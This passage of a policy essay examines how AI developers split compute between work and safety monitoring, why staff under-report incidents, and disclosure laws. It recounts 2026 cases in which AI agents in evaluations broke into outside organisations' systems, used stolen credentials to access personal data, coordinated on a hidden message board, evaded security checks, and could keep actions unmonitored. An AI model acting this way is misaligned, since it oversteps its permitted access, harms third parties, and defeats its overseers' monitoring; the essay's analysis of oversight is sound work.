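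If the developer keeps all the work, it gains 10 units and misses an extra 0.55 incidents a year. This is worthwhile only if a missed incident does less than 10/0.55, or about 18, units of harm, roughly nine weeks of the developer's work. A breach of another company could easily do more harm than that once lawsuits, repairs and lost trust are included. But the answer depends heavily on how common incidents are. If the developer expected one every ten years, cutting the work would be better only if a missed incident did more than about 182 units of harm, nearly two years of work.

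The developer could also choose to monitor the riskiest 40% of its work. If that 40% produced 80% of its incidents, the developer would miss 0.28 incidents a year instead of 0.64, and the break-even cost would rise to about 53 units. This is the best argument for keeping the work running, but it assumes that the developer knows which work is riskiest, as OpenAI thought it did before July.

Monitoring coverage also falls much faster than computing capacity if the developer cuts monitoring to protect the work. Full monitoring uses only a sixth of the computing power, so each percentage point of shortage removes six points of coverage. A 5% shortage leaves 70% of the work monitored, and a 15% shortage leaves 10%. If the developer instead cuts work and keeps monitoring all that remains, a 15% shortage reduces the work by 15%.

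A research manager with a deadline would probably keep all 100 units running, because losing 10 would delay a project that week and everybody on it would notice. Losing monitoring may even look like an improvement, since unmonitored work generates no alerts. If false alarms were spread evenly across the work, responders who had received ten a day would receive four. A manager who serves customers has a similar reason to protect the work. Security staff would be more likely to cut the work, because they deal with whatever the monitoring misses, but they may not control the queue.

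A recent public breach can lead a developer to cut work instead of safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused work that did not meet its new security standard, though it lacked secure environments rather than chips.

### What a rule would have to contain

No known published rule from OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer specifies what must be cut when computing power runs short, though one may exist. The closest thing is the priority OpenAI gave safety work when it moved to newly secured systems in August, but this applied only during the move and did not reserve any share of the chips.

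Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September 2026 that developers disclose how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators embedded at the company monitor such figures. It has published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This figure is far more informative than OpenAI's pledge was, but it covers only one week and leaves out the computing power that serves customers. Anthropic also set no minimum, so it would not break a promise if the share fell to 3%.

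A rule that outsiders could check would need a ledger like the one that *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes for verifying an industry slowdown. Companies would log each job's chip time and its owner or user, and would record which work each monitoring job checked. An auditor could then calculate how much work had run unmonitored. Companies would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of a random sample of projects they had classed as unrelated to capabilities. Any work that also made models more capable would count as capability research, so developers could not relabel product improvements as safety.

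Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean six percentage points of all computing power, an auditor could tell a 20% share from a 5% one but might not notice if a 6% share disappeared. A small guaranteed share would therefore need more precise records than a large one.

The rule would also have to state the minimum share for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Committing to one of the fixed shares he tested before knowing how well safety research works made the outcome only slightly worse, unless the safety work also made models more capable. His baseline results favour giving computing power to safety research early and taking it from customers. This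 reduced an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and an assumed 25% chance to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. The probabilities are assumptions rather than forecasts, but if early research is worth more, a pledge that a developer can put off until the pledge's last year is worth much less than the same amount of computing power spread evenly.

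Gan's model covers a whole period of rapid progress, whereas a shortage may last only days. During a short shortage, a developer can pause a training run more easily than it can turn away customers with contracts. Safety research can also wait a few days, so the rule could let other teams borrow its share of compute if they had to return it within the quarter. The same provision would keep chips from sitting idle when safety researchers didn't need them. A developer can postpone an evaluation if it also postpones the launch. Monitoring is the hardest to postpone, because reading the logs a week later may reveal a break-in too late to stop it.

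For monitoring, the developer could build the rule into the software that assigns jobs to machines. A job that needed 10 units would have to reserve 12, and it would not start until all 12 were free. In the example, the software would stop admitting work at 90 units, and no manager would have to choose between a deadline and a safeguard. Somebody would still need the power to override the rule in an emergency, for instance to keep a hospital's service running. That person should not be responsible for the delayed project. Each override should expire within a day or so, and the developer should record it in the ledger with the reason.

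## Why staff under-report, and what makes them report

Software can keep a job waiting until there are enough chips to monitor it, but developers depend on staff to tell a manager when something looks wrong and to explain what an alert means. Speaking up may delay a launch, draw blame or annoy the colleagues whose work has to stop. Researchers have found that staff in hospitals, nursing homes and construction leave a large share of problems unreported.

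### The engineer's choice

Suppose a team lead has seen a model get into a system it shouldn't be able to reach. Let *R* be the harm to the team lead from reporting this, *p* the chance that the problem comes out anyway, and *C* the penalty for having kept quiet if it does. Someone who weighs only these consequences reports when *R* is less than *p* × *C*. If *R* is 2, *C* is 10 and *p* is 0.1, the expected penalty for silence is 1 and the harm from reporting is 2, so such a team lead says nothing.

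The company can make reporting cheaper by granting immunity, or it can make silence riskier by monitoring more closely.

| | Cost of reporting | Chance the problem comes out | Expected cost of silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | Stay silent |
| Immunity | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | Report |
| Monitoring | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | Report |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | Report |

A penalty above 20 would also work in theory, but a company known for harsh punishment makes people afraid of being connected with any problem, which also raises *R*.

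Immunity removes only the losses that the company controls. If the team lead expects to lose 0.8 from blame and 1.2 from a missed launch, complete immunity from blame still leaves a loss of 1.2, and the team lead still says nothing. The company would also have to stop judging the team by its launch date.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell studied the legal version of this choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). An enforcement agency can offer people who report their own offences a guaranteed penalty about equal to the one they could expect if they kept quiet. Here, that means a guaranteed penalty of 1 instead of a one-in-ten chance of 10. People have as much reason as before to avoid the offence, the agency doesn't have to track down those who confess, and those who confess no longer risk the larger penalty. By this standard, immunity that cuts the reporter's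 loss to 0.5 is a little too generous, because it also halves the expected loss from causing the problem. A developer might accept that if it needs the information quickly.

Kaplow and Shavell's offenders know what they have done, but an engineer may be unsure whether there is a problem. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a real problem at *q*, and the company punishes silence only when the problem was real. The engineer then compares *R* with *q* × *p* × *C*. Reporting is worthwhile only if *q* is above 50% with immunity alone, 40% with monitoring alone, or 10% with both. An engineer who believes there is a 5% chance of a problem stays silent in every case, so better incentives don't help much when people underestimate the risk.

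### Losses on the way up

Each manager above the person who made a report then has to pass it on. If each of three levels passes on 70% of bad news, about 34% reaches the top (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). With only two levels, 49% would. For 90% to get through three levels, each would have to pass on nearly 97%.

This multiplication assumes that each manager drops problems independently of the others. If all three managers dismiss the same kinds of problem, anything that gets past the first also gets past the others, and 70% reaches the top. But then the leaders never hear about some kinds of problem, probably the unfamiliar ones that nobody knows how to classify.

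US injury statistics can miss injuries for at least two reasons. Washington State University's *Accident Under-Reporting and Safety Climate* explains that employees may not tell their employer about an injury, and the employer may not tell the regulator about injuries it knows of.

### Patient harm in American hospitals

Most studies of under-reporting ask people what they failed to report. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services, used a better method. The office, which audits the department, took a random sample of 780 patients discharged from hospital in October 2008, all covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Medical coders and nurses screened the records and doctors examined the suspicious cases, finding 302 events in which medical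 care had harmed a patient. The office then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had captured each event, and 189 hospitals answered for 293 of the 302.

| What happened | Events | Share of all events |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors found harm in the patient's records | 293 | 100% |
| The hospital's reporting system had captured it | 40 | 14% |
| The hospital investigated | 28 | 10% |
| The hospital changed a policy | 5 | 2% |

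Most of the loss came at the first step, before a manager could have blocked anything, so a hospital that streamlined only its upper levels would have learned of few additional events. Some of the loss at the last step was not a failure, because not every harmful event calls for a new policy.

Staff had reported only two of the 18 worst events, those that led to death or permanent disability. Four of the unreported deaths involved excessive bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

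Hospital administrators thought that staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable. Often nobody had made an obvious mistake, or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported, but these had gone unreported, and the administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would do it.

These explanations are weaker evidence than the 14% figure. The administrators were explaining, about two years later, why other people had not reported. If staff feared blame, the administrators may not have known, or may not have wanted to mention it. The 14% figure may be somewhat too low, because hospitals could have lost old reports or been reluctant to hand them over.

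The office's July 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, also counted events that hospitals had picked up through other surveillance systems, so its much better result is not directly comparable with the earlier one. Hospitals most often caught these events by reviewing medical records and monitoring patients in real time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They were still no more likely to catch severe events than temporary harm. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm, according to OPEN MINDS's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*.

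Hospitals reported little to outsiders unless they had to. They reported only seven of 79 events that no rule required them to report externally, according to an article reproduced in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025).

### Injuries at work

*Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies, in which the share of workers who had not reported an injury or illness ranged from 20% to 91%. The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things. In the study with the highest figure, 91% of nursing-home workers who had had low back pain at least once in three months had not claimed compensation, but many of them may have had nothing worth claiming for. The 20% is the share of carpentry apprentices who said they had ever failed to tell management about an injury.

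Workers were more likely to report serious injuries. In one Michigan study in the review, 74% of people with a diagnosed strain injury did not claim compensation, compared with 25% of those who missed more than a week of work. The hospital study found no such difference in reporting between lasting and temporary harm. An injured worker feels pain and loses wages, but a nurse may not connect a patient's decline with the treatment. An engineer watching a model is more like the nurse than the injured worker.

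Under-reporting was also associated with a company's safety climate, meaning employees' shared sense of how seriously the company takes safety. In a study of construction companies by Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), those with a poor climate left 81% of eligible injuries unreported and those with a good one left 47%, according to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*. Companies with a good climate therefore reported nearly three times as large a share of injuries. Comparisons like this can't establish that a good climate causes more reporting, since a third factor, such as better-trained managers, could improve both.

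Immediate supervisors may affect reporting more than the company as a whole does. Probst (2015), in *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organisations. Supervisors' enforcement of safety was a more consistent predictor of whether employees reported accidents than the organisation's safety climate was.

### Rewards for low counts

A company that wants fewer incidents may reward teams that have none. In the example, immunity had cut the team lead's loss from reporting to 0.5. If the team lead also loses a bonus worth 1 by reporting, the total loss rises to 1.5 and the team lead goes back to not reporting.

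The largest body of evidence comes from nursing homes. Medicare publishes each home's rate of serious falls to help people choose a home, and it calculates the rate from the homes' own reports. In *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), the inspector general's office examined falls that had put residents in hospital. The homes had left out nearly 18,400 of 42,000 such falls in the year to June 2023, according to NursingHome411's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025). The homes with the lowest published rates were the least likely to have reported these falls. Some of that pattern is arithmetic, because leaving out a fall lowers the rate. Careless record-keeping could produce the pattern as well as deceit, but a home is unlikely to have overlooked a resident going to hospital with a major injury.

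In the 2012 hospital study, by contrast, staff had reported every patient fall in the sample to their hospital's internal system. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and nursing homes reported to different systems for different purposes, but it fits the idea that people report more freely when nobody will rank them by how many incidents they report.

The evidence on safety prizes for individual workers is mixed. ENR's *Construction Injuries Still Are Under-Reported* described a survey of 135 plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters, 27% of whom had at some point not reported an injury. Most of these said the injury was too small to report. CPWR, the construction research centre that sponsored the work, found in focus groups that workers also wanted to stay eligible for safety prizes and feared that the employer would not rehire them.

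However, Kyung and colleagues cite a survey of 1,020 carpentry apprentices in which an incentive for avoiding injury was associated with more reporting, and discipline for injured workers with less. Neither survey was an experiment, and employers who offer prizes may also run better safety programmes. The case against punishing people who report is therefore stronger than the case against prizes. The nursing homes show the risk of publishing counts that nobody checks.

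### What pilots get for reporting

The best-known immunity scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can also avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though the FAA may still record the violation. The pilot must have broken the rule inadvertently, without committing a crime, causing an accident or showing a lack of qualification, and must have had no violation in the previous five years.

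Because the FAA can't use the report itself, the waiver is valuable to a pilot only if the FAA might learn of the mistake some other way. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may have seen it on radar, so it makes sense to file in case the FAA finds out. That reason disappears if the pilot is certain nobody noticed, though many pilots may still file to help others. The scheme therefore combines immunity with a fair chance of being caught, and a developer that offered immunity without monitoring might get far fewer reports from its staff.

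The system has other limits. The waiver binds only the regulator, so an airline can still discipline a pilot on its own evidence. Nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported, so a rise in reports could reflect more danger or more willingness to report. The FAA keeps the body that collects reports separate from the one that punishes. An AI developer whose managers both receive reports and decide promotions will find this separation harder to arrange, although it can use other reporting channels.

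### Concealment, misjudgement and normalisation

Some people who don't report a problem know that it matters and are hiding it from those who would act, while others have seen the same facts and sincerely concluded that it doesn't matter. An outsider may not be able to tell which happened. Rappin, Wuellner and Bonauto interviewed employers in Washington State who had left eligible injuries out of a national survey. Some had misunderstood the instructions or made data entry errors, and others refused to count an injury because they didn't believe that work had caused it.

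The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process, the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster. A group sees something outside the expected limits, finds a reason to accept it and suffers no harm. Its idea of normal then widens to include the anomaly. This can happen without anyone hiding anything or making a single obviously bad decision.

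Concealment, misjudgement and normalisation need different remedies. Monitoring and penalties can deter concealment, while clearer rules and better information can correct misjudgement. Countering normalisation requires either someone who has not grown used to the anomaly or a limit fixed in advance that the group can't quietly move.

### OpenAI's decision of June 27

On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call responders knew about the agents' message board but advised that the hacking evaluation could continue. The leaders who handled the server's failure eight days later did not know about the message board.

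Concealment is the least supported explanation. The monitoring software had already raised an alert, and the responders investigated it and advised somebody on what they found. Anyone trying to hide the problem would have had to deal with the alert. Nothing in OpenAI's technical report suggests that staff deleted records or misled a superior. But OpenAI was reporting on its own conduct, so the lack of such evidence counts for less than it would in an outside investigation.

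Misjudgement best fits the known facts. The responders could explain the alert by the evaluation's purpose, and OpenAI reports no sign that they knew how far the agents had already gone. In the model's terms, they may have thought *q* was low, in which case immunity would have made no difference.

Normalisation may have contributed, but the evidence is thinner. Another team had noticed the message board a month earlier, and no visible harm had followed. OpenAI also describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem that it constantly fights. It adds that it sometimes wants models to find shortcuts, which makes the line between the two hard to draw. Staff who often see such behaviour could easily come to treat a new form of it as more of the same. But normalisation, as Vaughan describes it, requires a group to accept an anomaly repeatedly, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether the responders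 in June knew what the team in May had seen.

It is unclear whether incentives played a part. Somebody would have lost time and results if the responders had stopped the evaluation, but OpenAI has not said whether the responders would have shared that loss, whether the evaluation had a deadline, or what would have happened to a responder who stopped it needlessly. Without those facts, nobody can estimate *R* or *C*. Pressure can also affect people who never weigh the consequences, by making them too ready to accept a harmless explanation.

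The published record therefore shows that signals failed to reach the responsible leaders, but it doesn't establish a motive or where the information was lost. The responders may have told nobody above them or sent a summary that left out the message board, or a manager may have read about it and not seen why it mattered. The messages from June 27, a list of who received them and the evaluation's schedule would settle much of this. OpenAI said in August that it was still examining the practices behind its early response.

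### Remedies and their limits

Looking for problems without waiting for a report has the strongest support. In the 2012 study, doctors reading patients' records found seven times as many harmful events as staff had reported. A developer could similarly have reviewers read samples of logs from runs that nobody has complained about. This also raises *p*, which gives staff a reason to speak first. But in the later study, hospitals with several kinds of surveillance still missed half the harm, and finding a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone pursues it. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which the inspector general's office had enough information.

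None of the 34 hospitals interviewed for the 2012 study kept a list of events that staff had to report, so the study recommended a list of what they should report. Staff had reported every fall, a danger that hospitals often focus on, but only one of 17 events involving catheters. Staff also need training on the list and a duty to use it, since they had reported none of the five events in the sample that were on a nationally recognised list of serious harms.

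OpenAI's planned escalation rules amount to a list of this kind. They should help when responders misjudge a problem, because responders would have to escalate listed behaviour even when it seemed to have an innocent explanation. They will help less with behaviour nobody has imagined. In April 2026, few people would have thought to list a message board on a package server. A catch-all entry, such as any use of a tool for something other than its purpose, would cover more behaviour but also produce far more reports.

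There is some experimental evidence that training increases reporting. The review by Kyung and colleagues includes one randomised trial, of 390 janitors, and lists safety training as a factor associated with more injury claims. Even in that trial, 84% of the injured janitors made no claim.

Immunity from punishment works for people who know they have made a mistake and fear the consequences. It doesn't help when what mainly deters people from reporting is a delayed launch, or when they see nothing wrong. It also needs an exception for deliberate acts, and nervous engineers may worry that the exception will be applied to them. Supervisors can ease that worry by thanking people for reports that turn out to be false alarms, which takes little effort.

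If these remedies work, they can produce too many reports for reviewers to read. Suppose a developer has ten serious problems a month. At first, staff send in ten reports, four of them about serious problems, and reviewers read them all. The company then makes reporting easy and safe, and staff send in 100 reports, nine of them about serious problems. If reviewers have time for only 40 and can't tell in advance which matter, they will find 3.6 serious problems on average, compared with four before. They would need to read at least 45 to do better.

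Banks have had this problem. Előd Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled banks that must report suspicious payments and pay a fine for missing a money launderer. If the fine is too high, banks report payments they barely suspect, and investigators learn less from each report. He suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for every report. A fee makes sense for a bank that files reports in bulk, but charging an engineer at an AI developer would bring back the personal penalty that immunity removes. Having a second person sort the reports quickly puts no burden on the engineer, though that person can dismiss a real warning for the same reasons the responders did in June.

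## Reporting channels, disclosure laws and outside checks

An employee whose manager has dismissed a warning needs someone else to report it to. Inside the company, that may be a compliance officer or a board member. Outside the company, the law protects reports to a few officials. Since October 2026, independent evaluators have also begun working inside some developers. The public usually learns about a problem only after these people do.

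### Channels inside the company

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or the board, according to the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison of developers' policies. The option of going to the board matters because the officer and the chief executive together decide whether to pause. Without it, an employee who thought a decision not to pause was wrong would have to report it to the officer who helped make it.

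OpenAI handles complaints about its Preparedness Framework under a company-wide Raising Concerns Policy, and promises to track and investigate each one. Its employees can also read summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's test results and recommendations, subject to confidentiality limits, so they may notice if leaders have rejected the group's advice. The institute found no reporting channel or protection against retaliation in the frameworks of Google DeepMind or Meta, though either company's general employment policies may include them.

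Channels like these suit employees who believe someone has broken a rule. The OpenAI team that noticed models reaching the internet from their sandbox in May 2026 may not have thought anyone had. A channel that also accepted reports of odd model behaviour would have suited them better.

### Exit agreements and shares

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company soon released most former employees from the clauses. But such a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. It also applies to former employees, whom the company can no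 longer discipline in other ways.

OpenAI later published its Raising Concerns Policy. The version of Anthropic's policy that the institute examined prohibits non-disparagement clauses that could discourage people from raising safety concerns.

Even without such clauses, employees who own shares can lose money by disclosing a problem. Someone with $2 million in shares loses $100,000 if a disclosure lowers the price by 5%, and rules against retaliation don't prevent that loss. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A public price makes the damage from a disclosure easy to see, but employees who can sell their shares will have less to lose by speaking. A listing also widens their legal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars listed companies from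 punishing employees who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, and misleading investors about safety could be such a fraud. It is too early to tell whether a listing will make employees more or less willing to speak.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026, several OpenAI researchers publicly criticised the company. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for mishandling sensitive information, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The Wall Street Journal alleged that the misconduct included sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation helping to analyse OpenAI's models, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses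 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*.

OpenAI said its dismissal of three safety researchers had nothing to do with their raising concerns. It said its investigation had found a more serious breach of trust than the one the researchers described in an open letter to its board and safety committees. The researchers warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly, according to Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

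Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the investigation. But even by OpenAI's account, the company punished people for how they handled information, while tolerating harsh opinions. Internal information might help someone decide whether a particular training run should have stopped, which a general opinion that AI is dangerous can't do. Whatever the three researchers did, employees who work with outside evaluators now have a reason to be cautious about what they share.

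### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. It applies to those that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice sets deadlines in days for the companies that have signed it.

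| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | The state | The AI Office |
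| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines differ far more than the deadlines do. California's largest fine for a single violation is $1 million, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every 26 minutes or so, so the fine would hardly affect a decision about a launch. The European maximum for the same developer would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

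SB 53 also makes a large developer's own framework legally binding, because the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer doesn't comply with it. This gives pause clauses some legal force, but it also gives developers an incentive to write vague ones, since a promise only to "consider" a pause is hard to break. The developer can still amend the framework if it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

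The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to reports made to outside evaluators.

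Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. The monthly updates make it harder for a manager to ignore a report, because the person who made it is expecting a reply. In the EU, the general whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. An audit doesn't depend on an employee recognising a problem or a developer deciding that it counts as an incident. But annual audits are too slow for anything urgent, since the auditor may learn of a breach many months after it happens.

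### Incidents that fall outside the definitions

None of these deadlines applies until an event meets the legal definition of an incident. SB 53 covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

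Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it could qualify as a reportable incident under SB 53 only if it involved deception. The agents evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The evaluation was meant to provoke hacking, but not deception of OpenAI. Whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe is debatable, and the developer makes the first judgement. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so the public may never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

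European law has a different gap. The Next Web pointed out that the AI Act's duties apply once a developer has placed a model on the market, whereas the model mainly responsible for the breach was for internal research. A second model was involved, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* described only one of the two as unreleased. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the released model's part in the attack but not the internal model's larger part. Signatories to the code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved.

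California's law also covers models that are used only inside the company. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. They must describe the risk, but they don't have to list every time a model got into someone else's computers.

OpenAI has proposed a duty that would cover many of these events. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, supported requiring prompt written notice to any organisation whose security a model circumvents without permission during development or evaluation. The duty would apply only if the model materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information, which excludes failed attempts. Developers would have to notify the victim but not the public. According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has called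 for a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on November 16 under two older laws, which cover public nuisance and unfair competition. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer faces.

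The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), but a court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations. It is also seeking an order to make OpenAI change its practices, which would probably matter more than the penalty.

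The gap between 80 and 27 doesn't prove that OpenAI hid the rest, because some of the incidents may have been trivial or still under investigation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. One incident can affect several organisations, so that figure doesn't settle whether OpenAI hid any incidents. OpenAI also cautions that a notification does not always mean an agent reached confidential information, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

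### How long disclosure took in 2026

The table shows what is publicly known about six cases. The date for Anthropic's earliest case comes from Anadolu Agency, and most of the other dates come from KTVU. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

| Developer and target | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the target | When the public learned | Who found it first |
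|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Target already knew of the attack | July 16 of the attack, July 21 of OpenAI's role | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, Services Australia | June | Unknown | Unknown | By October 2 | OpenAI, in a later review |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By July 30 | Date unknown | July 30 | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Google, three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | September 18 | Unknown |
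| Meta, one company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August 5 | Unknown |
| Possibly OpenAI, a Canadian government site | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September 28 | Transluce, a research lab |

The public learned of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face breach eight days after the attack ended. The delay was between 110 and 140 days in the Google case, depending on when in May the attacks took place, and at most about four months in the Australian case. A long delay may mean that the developer didn't notice the attack or that it noticed and said nothing, and the two call for different remedies. They can be separated only in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI took a week to recognise that the agents were its own and a day to say so. Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach by then.

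The missing dates are therefore a bigger problem than the long delays. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so nobody can tell whether a developer has met it without knowing the discovery date. A law could require every notice to include that date.

In the Australian case, a model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics from a Services Australia system. According to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI said the model had not accessed any individual's medical records. The company found the intrusion while reviewing its models' past activity, apparently because of the Hugging Face breach.

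Anthropic also found its cases after the fact, when its staff reviewed about 141,000 evaluation runs and concluded that Claude had broken into three organisations. If each break-in came from a single run, a reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had only about a 2% chance of finding any of them. Small samples of logs can reveal common problems, but a developer needs to search nearly all its runs to find rare ones.

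Google disclosed its cases only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Its Gemini model had guessed a password in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. The newspaper's questions suggest that somebody outside the disclosure process knew about the attacks, but they don't establish how long Google had known. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that gave its Muse model internet access during tests run by Irregular, the security company that later assessed Astra. Neither company made clear in its public account, in August or September, when it had told the victims.

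The Canadian case is the least certain because Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though it found tactics consistent with earlier activity that it had attributed to the company. If no one has to report failed attempts, outside researchers may be the only people who disclose them.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Before its shares could trade, Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors in a public filing, and investors can sue if a prospectus misleads them. It contained about 94 pages of risk factors, more than an earlier confidential version, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The filing described four models that had reached real computer systems during testing, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One was working on an impossible task when it found a stored password and used it to become an administrator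 of another organisation's system. It then changed settings and accessed an individual's personal data.

Anthropic attributed the failures to an error that left the test environment connected to the internet during tests with an outside partner. It said it had notified all the affected parties, but the filing did not name them, and NDTV's account gives no date for the notices. Readers therefore cannot match the four models to the three organisations that Anthropic announced in July.

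Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened protection against theft. A law written to protect investors thus led Anthropic to publish details about harm to third parties that it had not made public before. The law applies only to companies that are selling shares or have them listed, and only to facts that might matter to an investor, so it might not cover a small intrusion that embarrassed no prominent person or organization.

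### Why evaluators wanted to move in

Until recently, outside testers usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on company procedures that a tester who sees only the model cannot examine, such as whether the company's monitors cover everywhere a model runs.

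A short visit to the company solves only part of this problem. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research who studied the Hugging Face breach initially had only two days on site, though OpenAI later invited them back twice, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. In a later review of OpenAI's monitoring, they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the Straits Times reported that the reviewers had not verified those fixes.

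On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

### What the two companies have done since

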